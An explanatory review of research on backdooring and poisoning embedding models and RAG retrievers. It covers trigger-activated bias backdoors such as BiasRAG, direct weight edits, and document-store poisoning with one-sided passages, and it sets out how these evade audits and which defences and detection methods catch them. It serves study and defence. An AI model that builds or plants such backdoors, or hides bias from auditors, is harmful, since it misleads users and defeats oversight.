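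The study includes no embedding model trained on the benchmark data alone, so it can't show how many leaderboard places the model lost because of the poisoning. The researchers' attack on a text-to-speech model offers a rough comparison. They trained that model to sound drowsy whenever the text mentioned Amazon, and it fell from 15th to 20th on a text-to-speech leaderboard. The leaderboard's reference recordings are private, so the researchers could not train on them.

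An attacker can also borrow the reputation of a well-known model by publishing a modified copy of it. Suri and colleagues counted one month of downloads from Hugging Face, a large hub for public models, in spring 2025. The figures for derivative models, meaning altered versions of other models, varied widely by category:

| Category | All downloads | Downloads of derivatives | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
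| Text generation | 220.4 million | 82.8 million | 38% |
| Text-to-image | 27.5 million | 3.7 million | 14% |
| Feature extraction (includes embedding models) | 40.8 million | 1.2 million | 3% |

This route is much narrower for embedding models than for chatbots. Most downloads of derivative models in the feature-extraction category were of quantised copies, which store the weights less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Fine-tuned versions made up only 0.3% of the category's downloads, or roughly 120,000. An attacker might do better to present the altered model as a quantised copy, since users accept these from strangers. One person's quantised copy of a small Microsoft language model had 304,000 downloads in May 2025, against 316,000 for the original.

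Download counts are an imperfect guide to how many people use a model. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), by the security company HiddenLayer, describes a repository that imitated an OpenAI release. It was among Hugging Face's top trending entries, with over 200,000 downloads, before Hugging Face removed it. In another version of the report, HiddenLayer called that count "likely artificially inflated". The case shows that an impostor can become prominent on Hugging Face. This repository carried a program that stole data from Windows machines, which a malware scanner can look for, but a biased encoder need not contain any malicious code.

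### Would secret test data help?

Suri and colleagues propose that leaderboards split their benchmark data into three parts:

- A small public part lets developers learn the format and tune their models, but they may not train on it.
- A second part stays hidden and helps the maintainers check whether a model has trained on the public part anyway.
- The largest part is confidential and determines the final score. Trusted auditors can inspect it.

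MTEB's maintainers have since tried something similar. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces RTEB, a New Benchmark for Evaluating Retrieval Models* (2025) describes a retrieval benchmark with both open and private datasets. However, a notice on MTEB's *RTEB Multilingual* page says the maintainers have temporarily removed the "Private" column. The main leaderboard now also shows whether a model was trained on the benchmark's data, according to Futurum Group's *Does the New MTEB Leaderboard Set a New Standard*. If that label depends on what developers disclose, a dishonest developer can get around it.

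Keeping a benchmark's test data private would make it harder to climb the ranking by cheating, but it would not expose the bias. Suri and colleagues point out that an attacker facing a private benchmark can start from a model that already ranks high and limit how far the fine-tuning changes it. A benchmark with no queries about Amazon can't detect a change in how the model handles them, even if its test data is private.

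### Editing a retriever's weights

Fine-tuning adjusts weights gradually over many examples, but an attacker can also calculate a change to a few weights and write it directly into the model file. Liu, Zhang and colleagues did this to two public retrievers with a method they call CAREATTACK, described in *Conflict-Aware Retriever Editing for Knowledge Injection Attacks on LLM-Based RAG Systems* (2026).

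The attacker starts with a list of queries and, for each one, a few passages that the retriever should return. The method computes the direction that would move each query's embedding closer to those passages and further from the competing ones. It then solves for a small change to the weights that produces all these moves together. Some queries need conflicting changes to the same weights, so the method handles them in separate groups and then combines the results. A second stage adjusts the weights again to bring the rankings for other queries closer to those of the original model.

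The edit changed 1.58% of the weights in Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, one of the two retrievers. The researchers chose 100 queries from each of three datasets and five malicious passages per query. They also fine-tuned the edited model on harmless data, as a later user might, to see whether the effect would wear off. The table gives the average number of malicious passages in the top five results.

| Dataset | Original model | Edited model | Edited model after harmless fine-tuning |
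|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 4.72 | 5.00 | 4.96 |
| MS MARCO | 1.87 | 4.84 | 4.29 |
| Natural Questions | 2.65 | 4.93 | 4.80 |

On HotpotQA, adding the malicious passages to the store was enough, and editing the retriever made little difference. The edit mattered most on MS MARCO, where it also changed the answers that language models gave. Mistral-7B gave the attacker's answer to 3% of the questions with a clean store, 47% with the malicious passages added, and 93% with both the passages and the edited retriever. On every dataset, harmless fine-tuning removed less than a fifth of the edit's effect.

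The study found small side effects, measured as the change in the average number of correct passages in the top five for other queries. For Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B on MS MARCO, that average changed by 0.02, compared with 0.15 for LoRA, a common lightweight form of fine-tuning that also promoted fewer malicious passages. But a gain on one query can cancel a loss on another, so individual rankings may have changed more than the average did.

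Liu and colleagues describe their work as the first to use this kind of editing against RAG, but *DisarmRAG* (2025) had already edited a retriever. *DisarmRAG* also tested a cruder attack, training the retriever directly to raise the chosen similarities. This cut the retriever's recall, the share of relevant documents it finds, by 77% on one benchmark, a drop that a routine quality check would catch.

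CAREATTACK is evidence that a small edit can control the results for particular questions, but not that it can build in a preference about a topic. The researchers tested the edit on the same 100 queries they had used to calculate it, so the test doesn't show whether a reworded question would also return the malicious passages. The Amazon model, by contrast, was tested on new queries.

### Making a face unrecognisable

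The simplest weight edits come from face recognition. In *Facial Misrecognition Systems*, Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023) made a model fail on people they chose, using ordinary photographs and no further training. The system classifies two photographs as showing the same person if the angle between their embeddings is below a threshold.

The embeddings of all photographs of one person normally point in nearly the same direction, and the attack removes that direction. For example, two photographs of the same person might have embeddings (0.1, 0, 0.995) and (−0.1, 0, 0.995). Their cosine similarity is 0.98, almost entirely because of the third coordinate. Removing that coordinate leaves (0.1, 0) and (−0.1, 0), which point in opposite directions. After the attack, the person's embeddings mostly reflect the small differences between photographs. Other people's embeddings hardly change, because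 in a space with hundreds of dimensions they have only a small component along the removed direction.

A related edit removes the direction in which two people's embeddings differ, so their photographs end up in the same region of the embedding space and are matched as one person.

Zehavi and colleagues tested both edits on FaceNet, a face recognition model. When they targeted one of ten celebrities, the edited model failed to match two photographs of that person between 97.0% and 98.3% of the time. Its accuracy on other people stayed within 0.1 percentage points of the original 99.35%. With all ten edits in the same model, accuracy was 98.87%. In the merging test, the edited model matched photographs of Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson as the same person 98.5% of the time.

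Merging was less reliable in other conditions. Across random pairs of people, it succeeded 94.8% of the time on the standard test set. On a harder set of look-alikes, which requires a stricter threshold, it succeeded 68% to 77% of the time, depending on the model's original training data.

For text, the nearest equivalent would be an encoder that can't tell two firms apart, so that a search for one brings up the other's scandals. Zehavi and colleagues define their attacks in terms that could apply beyond faces, but they tested them only on faces. The edit relies on a person's photographs forming a tight cluster. Texts about a firm vary more because they may concern its products, its share price or a lawsuit. The same edit would probably be less precise for them.

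### Changing the vector after the encoder has finished

An attacker who controls the software around an encoder can leave the weights alone and alter the output. Roh, Yuan and Mao (2024), in *FAMEBIAS*, did this to Stable Diffusion 2, a model that generates pictures from text. Its text encoder turns the words of a prompt into vectors, which guide the image generator. When the prompt contains a chosen word, the attack replaces that word's vector with a blend:

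e_new = α · e_person + β · e_word

Here e_word is the original vector, e_person is the vector for a public figure's name, and α and β set the strength of each. A request for a picture of a chef can then produce a chef who looks like a particular politician.

The researchers combined ten job words with eight public figures and generated 960 images. LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, judged that 53% of the images showed the intended figure and 65% still fitted the job. The two aims could conflict. LLaVA judged that every "doctor" image altered to show Narendra Modi looked like Modi and none looked like a doctor, while the "soldier" images altered the same way all looked like a soldier and none looked like Modi.

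Some of the failures may be judging errors by LLaVA. It detected a likeness to the singer Shakira in very few images. When the researchers adjusted the blend to make the figure more female, human raters consistently recognised Shakira in the new pictures, but LLaVA still answered "no" every time. Roh and colleagues call their results preliminary, and the individual scores are rough because there were only four images for each combination of word, person and phrasing.

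One defence erases the public figure from the image generator. In a test, no image then showed that person, but only about 9% still fitted the job, so the defence ruined the model for those prompts.

The same idea could work in a search engine, by blending the vector for a query about one firm with the vector for an accusation, though Roh and colleagues did not test this. A search engine would leave less room for error than an image generator, because too strong a blend would return pages about the accusation that have nothing to do with the firm.

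### What each attack needs and what trace it leaves

| Study | What the attacker needs | What changes | Possible trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suri and colleagues | The model file, several hundred examples and users who adopt the result | Rankings for queries that name the company | Weights differ from the parent's, as in any fine-tuned model |
| Liu and colleagues | The model file, a list of queries and malicious passages in the store | Rankings for the listed queries | Changes confined to a small part of the model |
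| Zehavi and colleagues | The model file and some photographs of each target | Matches involving the chosen people | A missing dimension in the last layer |
| Roh and colleagues | Control of the encoder's output in the running system | Images for prompts with the chosen word | The word's vector differs from a clean encoder's |

The trace in the face recognition model is the most distinctive, because ordinary training almost never leaves a layer with a missing dimension. But Zehavi and colleagues describe a version of the edit that hides this trace, and a change limited to the last layer then looks like normal fine-tuning.

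Comparing a model file with its public parent shows whether someone altered the weights. If the publisher claimed to offer an exact copy, any difference disproves the claim. If the publisher described the model as fine-tuned, the weights should differ anyway, so the comparison reveals little about why they were changed. It may also miss an attack like FAMEBIAS, since the model file can be genuine while other software alters the vectors. To detect such an attack, an auditor has to compare the running system's vectors with those from a clean encoder.

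Comparing behaviour is more informative if the auditor tries the right inputs. A test that swaps the names of large companies would very likely include Amazon and reveal the preference that Suri and colleagues planted. The queries in a CAREATTACK list don't have to share a name or a topic, so an auditor might have to try those exact queries, or very similar ones, to notice anything wrong.

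## Can a bias stay hidden until a trigger appears?

A name-swapping test of this kind can miss a backdoor that skews embeddings only when a trigger and a particular topic appear together. If the backdoor works as intended, test inputs that mention the topic without the trigger won't reveal the skew.

Testing more ordinary inputs gives a better estimate of untriggered skew but does little to reveal skew that depends on a trigger. Suppose the trigger turns up in one of every 100,000 genuine queries. An auditor who runs 10,000 such queries has about a 10% chance of including it at all, and a single odd result would barely change the average. Comparing the model with its parent has the same limit, because the difference in skew between the two, ΔB, can be zero on every sentence the auditor tries and large once the trigger is present.

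The attacker has to choose how rare the trigger should be. A string that nobody types by chance is hard to discover, but it has no effect until someone puts it in a query. A common word affects many users, but an auditor is more likely to find it.

### How BiasRAG ties a bias to a trigger

In *Your RAG is Unfair*, Bagwe, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2025) tried to hide a bias against a social group inside a retriever. In the first phase of their attack, BiasRAG, the attacker publishes an altered query encoder for others to download. In the second, the attacker gets biased documents into the document stores of systems that may have adopted that encoder.

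The training has three aims:

- Triggered queries about the target group should move toward biased words.
- Triggered queries about other groups should stay close to the documents that answer them.
- Queries without the trigger should stay close to the documents that answer them and away from the biased words.

Each aim has its own loss, and training minimises a weighted sum:

L = L_target + λ₁ L_others + λ₂ L_clean

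The weights λ₁ and λ₂ lie between 0 and 1 and control how strongly training protects normal behaviour. All three losses have the same form as InfoNCE. For a triggered query about the target group, the biased words are the positive, and the document that answers the query is one of the negatives. Without the trigger, that document is the positive and the biased words are among the negatives. The trigger is the only difference between the two cases, as the company name was in the training data of Suri and colleagues.

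The bias appears only when both the trigger and the group are present, so an auditor who guessed the trigger but tried it on the wrong group should still see normal results.

The attack changes only the query encoder. The retriever in the experiments, DPR (Dense Passage Retrieval), has one encoder for queries and another for documents. Operators usually leave the document encoder unchanged because changing it means re-embedding the whole store. An altered query encoder works with the existing document vectors, which still match what a clean document encoder would produce. Many newer embedding models use the same weights for queries and documents, which would make it harder to alter how queries are encoded without also altering how documents are encoded. Bagwe and colleagues did not test such a model.

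The added documents give the retriever biased text to return. The attacker writes them to be similar to queries about the group in general, to read naturally and to push the language model's answer toward the chosen bias. In one example, the user asks for a description of the entertainer Edie Adams. The normal answer calls her a comedienne, actress and singer. When the query contains the trigger and the retrieved documents include a planted text, the answer adds that she was never afraid to play "the doting wife", a phrase copied from the planted text.

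The BiasRAG triggers are short, meaningless strings, so the attacker also needs a way to get them into users' queries. Bagwe and colleagues suggest that users might copy and paste text that contains one, or that it might arrive through a link. As a fallback, they mention using an ordinary phrase, which would activate the bias more often and be easier to notice.

### What the experiments found

The main experiments paired DPR with GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI language model. The researchers tested text generation with BOLD, a dataset of prompts for studying bias in open-ended writing. They tested question answering with BBQ, a dataset of questions that check whether a model relies on stereotypes. In the religion experiments, the target group was Jews, and the other groups were Muslims, Sikhs and Hindus.

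An answer counted toward success if it contained at least one word from a list linked to the chosen bias. The attack success rate is the share of such answers from the attacked system minus the share from a clean system.

| Task | Target group, with trigger | Other groups, with trigger | Target group, without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text generation | 90.05% | 6.92% | 22.02% |
| Question answering | 75.09% | 12.67% | 15.19% |

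Bagwe and colleagues also ran the attack against women, elderly people and African Americans, with success rates between 68% and 78% depending on the group and the kind of bias. In a comparison of four language models on BOLD, the success rate ranged from 63.92% with GPT-2 to 84.99% with LLaMA-2. The attack probably works across models because the altered encoder chooses the documents before the language model receives them. All four models are several years old, and a current one might be less likely to repeat a stereotype from a retrieved page.

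Removing either phase weakened the attack. The rate was 59.20% with the planted documents but a clean encoder, and 61.29% with the altered encoder but no planted documents. Bagwe and colleagues say the phases amplify each other. However, if the phases worked independently at those rates, at least one would succeed about 84% of the time, not far below the 90.05% for both together.

The researchers fine-tuned the altered retriever further to test whether the backdoor would survive an operator's own training. The success rate was 59.21% after 10 training steps and 60.10% after 20. If the success rate started at 90.05%, the attack lost about a third of its effect in the first 10 steps and then held steady. Twenty steps is very little training, so this is weak evidence of what would happen if an operator fine-tuned on thousands of examples.

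### Problems with the evidence

The success measure is crude because its list of several hundred stereotype words includes many ordinary adjectives, such as "honest", "popular" and "kind". The list also includes "religious", so a neutral sentence about a religious community can count as a stereotype. Subtracting the clean system's rate removes some of these false positives, but not those that arise because the attacked system retrieves different documents.

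In the religion experiments, a planted document reached the top five results for 73.5% of triggered queries, below the 90.05% success rate for answers. If both figures describe the same kind of query, some answers counted as successes even though no planted document was in the top five. Bagwe and colleagues acknowledge that human judgements of bias would make the findings more reliable.

Several other results fit poorly with the paper's description of them:

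| Description in the text | Reported results |
|---|---|
| Less than 0.6% loss of utility | The right document reached the top five for 82.19% of clean queries, down from 90.22%. Answer accuracy fell by 2.2 points in generation and 7.8 in question answering. |
| 93.41% success with both phases | 90.05% in the matching table |
| Success stays above 59% under every defence | 57.23% with a perplexity filter |

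The drop in retrieval is uncertain, because there were only three runs and their results varied by four or five points. But in every reported comparison with the clean system, accuracy fell by well over 0.6 points. On two further datasets, it fell by 7.3 and 8.5 points.

The defence results are the hardest to interpret because the rate with no defence is given as 59.20% rather than 90.05%. Rewriting the queries gave 60.80%, and filtering the data gave 62.55%. None of the defences did much if the baseline is 59.20%, but each removed roughly 30 points if it is 90.05%. The rate with a clean encoder is also 59.20%, so the defence tests may have measured the planted documents alone. That would explain why rewriting the query made no difference, even though it could easily delete a meaningless string.

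Bagwe and colleagues say the attack is "undetectable under standard fairness evaluations", but the most direct evidence against this is the 22.02% rate for the target group without the trigger. If this is an attack success rate like the others, the share of ordinary answers about the group that contained biased words was 22 percentage points higher for the attacked system than for the clean one. An auditor with 100 answers from each system could probably detect that gap, which would be about three standard errors. Some other untriggered rates are lower, down to 7.44% for derogatory language about African Americans, and would take several hundred answers to detect.

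The 22.02% is more plausibly an attack success rate than an accuracy, although the paper also labels this measure "clean accuracy". If it were an accuracy, the attack would have wrecked ordinary answers about the group, which contradicts the 83.21% accuracy that the researchers report elsewhere. In the fine-tuning results, however, the measure does seem to be accuracy, because the clean system scores 87.10%, and a clean system can't have an attack success rate of 87% when the rate measures its difference from itself. It's also hard to see why adding biased documents would lower the untriggered attack success rate to 22.02%, when it was 54.14% with the altered encoder alone.

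The reported results don't include association tests or counterfactual pairs applied to the encoder itself, so they don't establish that those tests would miss the backdoor. They show a large gap between triggered and untriggered queries, and between the target group and the others, but not that the attacked system looks clean without the trigger. An operator with no clean version for comparison might still miss the difference, since 82% retrieval accuracy is not suspicious in itself.

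### Grammatical errors as a trigger

An earlier experiment on DPR separates the two conditions more cleanly, although it doesn't involve bias against a group. Long and colleagues used grammatical errors as the trigger, so users could activate the backdoor by accident. They took 27 kinds of error from essays by learners of English and inserted them into a fifth of the question-and-passage pairs used for training, keeping the pairs correctly matched. The model learned to match ungrammatical queries with ungrammatical passages.

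The researchers then inserted errors into 10,000 of the 21 million Wikipedia passages in the store, or 0.048%, to simulate an attacker's documents. The table compares a clean retriever with the backdoored one on the top five results for each query.

| Question set | Right passage found, clean retriever | Right passage found, backdoored retriever | Attacker's passage found, correct queries | Attacker's passage found, queries with errors |
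|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 68.50% | 67.37% | 0.53% | 18.92% |
| WebQuestions | 59.50% | 59.74% | 0.30% | 12.50% |
| CuratedTREC | 69.88% | 68.88% | 0.43% | 8.79% |
| TriviaQA | 70.51% | 71.09% | 0.79% | 41.89% |
| SQuAD | 33.48% | 34.06% | 1.46% | 52.22% |

With grammatically correct queries, the backdoored retriever was almost as accurate as the clean one and seldom returned an attacker's passage, so a test using only such queries would have found very little. The main results lack a useful control, a clean retriever given ungrammatical queries, so it's unclear how much of the effect comes from a natural tendency to match errors with errors. The attack is also harder than the small share of altered passages suggests, because the attacker has to alter a far larger share of the training pairs.

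The backdoor's success depended heavily on the developer's choice of negatives. On WebQuestions, queries with grammatical errors retrieved an attacker's passage 3.45% of the time when the model trained only on in-batch negatives, and 59.94% when it trained only on hard negatives. In-batch negatives sometimes include other altered passages, so training pushes ungrammatical queries away from them and partly undoes the backdoor. Hard negatives come almost entirely from clean text. To test this explanation, Long and colleagues removed the altered passages from the negatives in a set-up that mixed both types, and the rate rose from 10.33% to 50.10%.

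The stronger backdoor was also easier to notice, because when training used only hard negatives, correct queries retrieved an attacker's passage 14.47% of the time. BiasRAG's untriggered rate may have a similar cause, since its training must also teach the model opposite responses to nearly identical queries.

This kind of trigger could skew results between users instead of between topics. People writing in a second language probably make more of these errors, so they would see more of the attacker's documents than fluent writers asking the same questions. An auditor who used only clean, templated queries would miss this skew, but testing real queries with their mistakes left in might reveal it even if the auditor didn't know the trigger. Paraphrasing queries before the search also removed errors, but Long and colleagues note that it can change a query's meaning.

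### Successors in 2026

In *Backdoor in the Loop*, Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026) show that a triggered attack doesn't need planted documents. They studied agentic search, in which a language model writes a series of queries and reads the results before it answers. The attacker supplies only the retriever. When the trigger appears in the user's question, the retriever ranks irrelevant passages above useful ones. The original question accompanies each new query, so the trigger keeps working throughout the search.

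Without the trigger, the researchers' backdoored retrievers changed answer quality by at most 1.92 points in either direction on F1, a score out of 100 for overlap with the correct answer. With the trigger, F1 fell by between 18.8 and 30.9 points. Some triggers were common English words, so ordinary questions containing one could activate the backdoor.

Xu and colleagues also trained a retriever to keep returning one chosen document, already in the store, as the queries changed. An attacker might use the same approach to promote a hostile article about a firm or group without adding any text, though the study didn't test for bias.

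The clearest demographic result comes from image search. Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, altered the program code of BLIP, a model that places pictures and captions in a shared embedding space. The altered code adds a fixed vector to the text encoder's internal activations when the trigger is present:

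h_new = h + s · T(x)

Here h is the normal activation and s is a direction that separates text about men from text about women. T(x) is 1 if the input x contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. When T(x) is 0, the model is designed to compute exactly what it did before the attack. BiasRAG, by contrast, has to learn normal behaviour through training and achieves it imperfectly.

With the trigger, the share of top-ranked pictures showing women rose from 15.2% to 65.1%. When the researchers reversed the direction of the bias, the share showing men rose from 30.8% to 75.9%. These figures measure the rankings directly, without relying on a list of suspicious words.

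The skew reduced search quality. At the settings that produced those figures, the correct picture ranked first for 11.7% of triggered queries in the test skewed toward women and 15.6% in the test skewed toward men. When Briglia and colleagues applied the change in the last layers of the encoder, nearly all the top pictures showed the chosen gender, but the correct picture almost never ranked first. The trigger was an ordinary word for a gender, so an audit that used gendered queries would have activated the backdoor. A rare string would have hidden it better.

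Neither experiment replicates BiasRAG. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on RAG, lists BiasRAG as the only backdoor attack aimed at fairness and mentions no replication. Bagwe and colleagues have not released their full code, though they may share it with verified researchers. To settle the open questions, researchers replicating the attack would have to run the same prompts with and without the trigger on both the attacked and the clean system, and have people judge whether the answers are biased.

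## Can added documents skew results if the model is untouched?

An attacker who leaves the encoder alone can still skew a search by adding many documents close to certain queries in the embedding space. Suppose a store holds ten pages on whether a city should ban cars from its centre, five for and five against. The retriever passes the five closest pages to a language model. If someone adds five more pages against the ban, each slightly closer to the query than the existing ones, the language model receives only arguments against, even though the encoder has placed every page correctly. BiasRAG's planted documents also worked fairly often with a clean encoder.

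Tests of the encoder would miss this, so an auditor has to test the document store separately.

### True but one-sided passages

The added pages don't have to contain falsehoods. In *Epistemic Bias Injection*, Wu and Saxena (2025) study an attacker who adds passages that are factually correct but argue for one side. In one example, a user asks whether the HPV vaccine is safe for adolescents, and a planted passage says that several parents have reported lasting fatigue in their children. Such reports can exist whether or not the vaccine causes fatigue. The attacker can't see the encoder, the language model or the documents already in the store.

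To measure which side a passage takes, Wu and Saxena begin with a set of anchor passages that answer the same question from different viewpoints. They embed the anchors and use principal component analysis to find the direction u along which the embeddings vary most:

u = arg max Var(A·u), with ‖u‖ = 1

Each row of the matrix A is one anchor's embedding. The polarization score of a passage d is the component of its embedding e(d) along that direction, and its bias is the distance from the score of a reference passage, such as one that people have labelled neutral:

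PS(d) = uᵀe(d)

ΔPS = |PS(d) − PS(d_ref)|

For example, three anchors about the car ban might have embeddings (0.9, 0.4), (0.9, 0) and (0.9, −0.4). They share the first coordinate, which reflects the topic, and differ only in the second. The direction u is then (0, 1), and the scores are 0.4, 0 and −0.4.

The calculation finds the largest difference between the anchors, which might not be opinion. If half were news reports and half were personal stories, the score might measure genre instead. Wu and Saxena compared the scores with ratings by GPT-5.2, an OpenAI language model, which placed passages about 50 questions on a seven-point scale from opposition to support. The average rank correlation was 0.896. They did not use human raters or determine how large a shift a reader would notice.

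### What the added passages did

The attack has a language model write eight passages with different viewpoints, uses the score to pick the most extreme passage on each side, and has the model write ten variations of each. The researchers computed these scores with a different encoder from the victim's. About three quarters of the variations achieved both aims of being closer to the query than the genuine passages and more extreme.

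The main tests used 452 open-ended questions and 4,662 Wikipedia pages, with a retriever that returned the top five passages. A single planted passage reached the top five about 95% of the time. When the attacker planted five passages, they filled more than 90% of the top-five slots.

The answers also shifted, which Wu and Saxena measure as a percentage of the average size of the answers' scores before the attack. With five planted passages, answers from a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model shifted by 125% when the attacker favored one side and 203% when the attacker favored the other. The shifts for GPT-4.1 were 115% and 185%. A single planted passage produced shifts of about 40% for GPT-4.1, compared with 67% and 92% for the DeepSeek model. On a set of Reddit conversations, five passages shifted the DeepSeek model's answers by only about a third.

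The instructions told the language models to think critically and reach their own conclusion instead of summarising the passages. Wu and Saxena take the results as evidence that critical-thinking instructions don't help. But asking a model for a conclusion may push it to take a side, and asking it to set out both sides might have produced smaller shifts.

Fact-checking did not expose the planted passages. An automated checker based on Wikipedia could not judge roughly 70% of the sentences in both the planted and the genuine passages. Of the sentences it could judge, it rated 73% to 79% of the planted ones and 63% of the genuine ones as supported. This is fairly weak evidence that the planted text was true, since most of it went unchecked, but it shows that such a filter would be more likely to reject the genuine passages.

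### Filtering by polarization score

Wu and Saxena's defence, BiasDef, looks for passages that are both unusually relevant and unusually one-sided:

1. Retrieve more candidates than the language model needs.
2. Compute a polarization score for each one, using the candidates themselves as anchors.
3. Try every possible similarity cut-off. Each splits the candidates into a group closer to the query and a group further away.
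4. Choose the cut-off at which the two groups' polarization scores differ most, and treat the closer group as suspect.
5. Clear suspects whose scores resemble those of the other group, and add any remaining candidates whose embeddings lie near the suspects.
6. Remove the suspects and pass on the best of the rest.

The fourth step measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL = Σ P(i) log [ P(i) / Q(i) ]

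Here P(i) and Q(i) are the shares of the closer and further groups, respectively, with scores in interval i. Wu and Saxena prove that the divergence has a local peak at the correct cut-off if every planted passage is more relevant than every genuine one and lies beyond all of them on the same side. Real passages often break these conditions, so the method needs the fifth step.

The table compares BiasDef with other retrieval methods when the attacker adds five passages. Where a cell has two figures, each is for attacks toward one of the two sides. MMR and SMART favour variety in the results. The query-noise method also searches with randomly altered copies of the query and combines the results.

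| Method | Relevant genuine passages in top five, no attack | Relevant genuine passages in top five, attacked | Shift in answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 64% | 6%, 7% | 125%, 203% |
| MMR | 34% | 26%, 27% | 87%, 118% |
| SMART | 35% | 26%, 27% | 80%, 105% |
| Query noise | 58% | 5%, 6% | 122%, 202% |
| BiasDef | 56% | 48%, 48% | 28%, 12% |

BiasDef did much better than the alternatives and added about half a second per query. It also removed some genuine passages when there was no attack, probably because it searches for a suspect group whether or not one exists.

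BiasDef removed every planted passage for more than 70% of queries. Yet when the attacker added five passages, planted text still made up 19% of the top five results on average. The failures must therefore be concentrated in a minority of queries, where planted text took up about half of the results or more. An operator who looked only at the average would miss this concentration.

The evaluation also favours BiasDef, because the filter removes passages with extreme polarization scores and the researchers judged success by the same kind of score. They did not test an attacker who writes passages to evade it. Planted passages that were less relevant or less extreme than intended got past the filter about three times as often as the others. A patient attacker could add milder passages, though each would probably have less effect.

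### Editing the stored vectors as well

The query-noise method comes from *Bias Amplification in RAG*, by Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), who designed it to defend against their own attack, BRRA. BRRA doesn't change the encoder or the language model, but it requires far more access than the ability to submit documents. Besides planting biased text, the attacker alters the planted documents' stored vectors, places them first in the index, changes the prompt and writes new documents based on the biased answers.

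The change to the vectors uses subspace projection. If h is a document's vector and q is the query's, the attack computes the part of h that points along q and adds more of it:

h′ = h + λ · [ (h · q) / ‖q‖² ] q

Suppose the query is at (1, 0), the document is at (0.6, 0.8) and λ is 1. The document's component along the query is (0.6, 0). Adding λ times this component to the document vector gives (1.2, 0.8), which raises the cosine similarity from 0.60 to 0.83. Embedding the text again would expose the change, as it would for any overwritten vector.

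BRRA increased the share of stereotyped answers in every model and category that Wang and colleagues tested. For gender questions with a positive framing, GPT-4o-mini's share rose from 33% before the attack to 80% after it. Llama-3-8B's share rose from 20% to 90% for stereotypes about age and from 30% to 55% for race. Most of these percentages are consistent with samples of only 15 to 20 questions, so the differences between models and categories are unreliable.

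Simpler attacks that only add documents also skewed the answers. On the gender questions, planting documents alone raised GPT-4o-mini's share of stereotyped answers from 33% to 57% with a positive framing and to 50% with a negative one. Hiding instructions in the documents raised it to about 75%, close to the 80% for the full attack.

It's unclear how much the projection contributed. Wang and colleagues report that planted documents appeared in the results for every query, even when they used BM25, which ranks documents by matching words and doesn't use embeddings. Editing a vector can't affect BM25, so the wording of the documents must have been enough in that case.

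### One encoder, several image collections

A collection can skew results without an attacker. In *Fairness in vision-language text-to-image retrieval*, Lazzaro, Cinà and colleagues (2026) ran the same encoders on image collections with different proportions of men and women. They measured how often the top five images showed a person of the same gender as the one in the correct image. The table shows how much this rate differed, in percentage points, between queries about women and queries about men.

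| Encoder | Half men | 30% men | 70% men |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 3.7 | 23.6 | 15.1 |
| CLIP-DEB, trained to reduce gender bias | 10.6 | 31.6 | 11.6 |
| BLIP-2 | 2.0 | 17.1 | 11.6 |

An auditor who tested CLIP only on the balanced collection would report a 3.7-point gap and miss the 23.6-point gap that users of the second collection see. Testing only on the second collection would reveal the larger gap but not its cause. The 23.6-point gap also needs a baseline, because picking images at random from a collection with 30% men would produce a 40-point gap.

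Lazzaro and colleagues then added an attack they call FairLess. For each query, the attacker takes a picture that matches except for the person's gender or skin tone, and changes its pixels slightly to bring its embedding closer to the query's. A search for a female soccer player might then return a man playing soccer. The attacker knows which encoder the system uses but not the user's exact wording.

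With the balanced gender collection, one such image ranked first for 99.2% of queries in CLIP and 77.1% in BLIP-2. BLIP-2's rate fell to 14.7% when it used a scoring method the attacker had not planned for. With five images per query, the correct picture almost never appeared in CLIP's top five.

The attack made one of the fairness measures look better. CLIP's gender gap for the top-ranked image fell from 2.7 points to zero because nearly every query returned a person of the wrong gender after the attack. An auditor who checked only the gap between groups would conclude that the system had become fair. An auditor who also checked accuracy would see the problem, because the correct image ranked first for 29% of queries before the attack and almost none after it.

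A fainter alteration succeeded for 54% of queries in CLIP in the collection balanced for skin tone, and its success rate was 17 points higher for queries about darker-skinned people. The attack widened the accuracy gap in favour of lighter-skinned people from 10 points to 16.5.

Re-embedding a FairLess image won't expose it, because the stored vector matches the altered file. Compressing images before embedding removes some of the alteration. Lazzaro and colleagues found that this weakened the attack but did not stop it, and an attacker who expected compression could plan for it.

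### Which spaces are easiest to crowd?

Some embedding spaces make it easier for a few documents to be retrieved for many queries. In *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, Ben-Tov and Sharif attacked a range of text retrievers with passages that combine the attacker's message with text optimised to match queries on a topic. In a demonstration, they added ten such passages to a collection of Harry Potter books, and a RAG system gave answers heavily biased in favour of the villain, Voldemort. They found that two properties of a retriever made it more vulnerable.

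One is ranking by dot product instead of cosine similarity. The dot product also depends on the vectors' lengths, so a long document vector scores higher for every query it points even roughly toward. For a query vector of length 1, a document vector with a cosine of 0.5 and a length of 2 scores 1.0, ahead of a better match with a cosine of 0.8 and a length of 1. The optimised passages had long vectors. Scaling every embedding to length 1, as EmbeddingGemma 2 does, removes this advantage.

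The other property is anisotropy, the bunching of embeddings into narrow cones. If a large set of queries has an average cosine similarity of ρ with one another, a single vector can have an average cosine similarity of up to about √ρ with them, which is 0.32 when ρ is 0.1 and 0.77 when ρ is 0.6. One planted document can therefore compete for many more queries in a bunched space, but a high average doesn't guarantee a high rank because genuine documents also score higher there.

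Before looking at any particular group or topic, an auditor can check which similarity measure the system uses and how similar unrelated texts are on average. The results show how vulnerable the system is, but not whether anyone has attacked it.

### Looking for coordinated passages

Planted passages that make the same case tend to lie close together. Li, Guo and Xu (2027), in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, use this to look for attacks among the retrieved passages. Their method, CoordGuard, gives each pair of passages i and j a weight:

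W(i, j) = S(i, j) · min(s(i), s(j))

S(i, j) is the similarity between the two passages, and s(i) and s(j) are their similarities to the query. The weight is high only if the passages resemble each other and both are relevant. CoordGuard links pairs whose weight is unusually high for that query, and the linked passages form groups. It scores each group by multiplying its average internal similarity, its average relevance and the logarithm of one plus its size. One version always removes the top-scoring group, while a gated version removes it only if its score is higher than most scores from clean searches.

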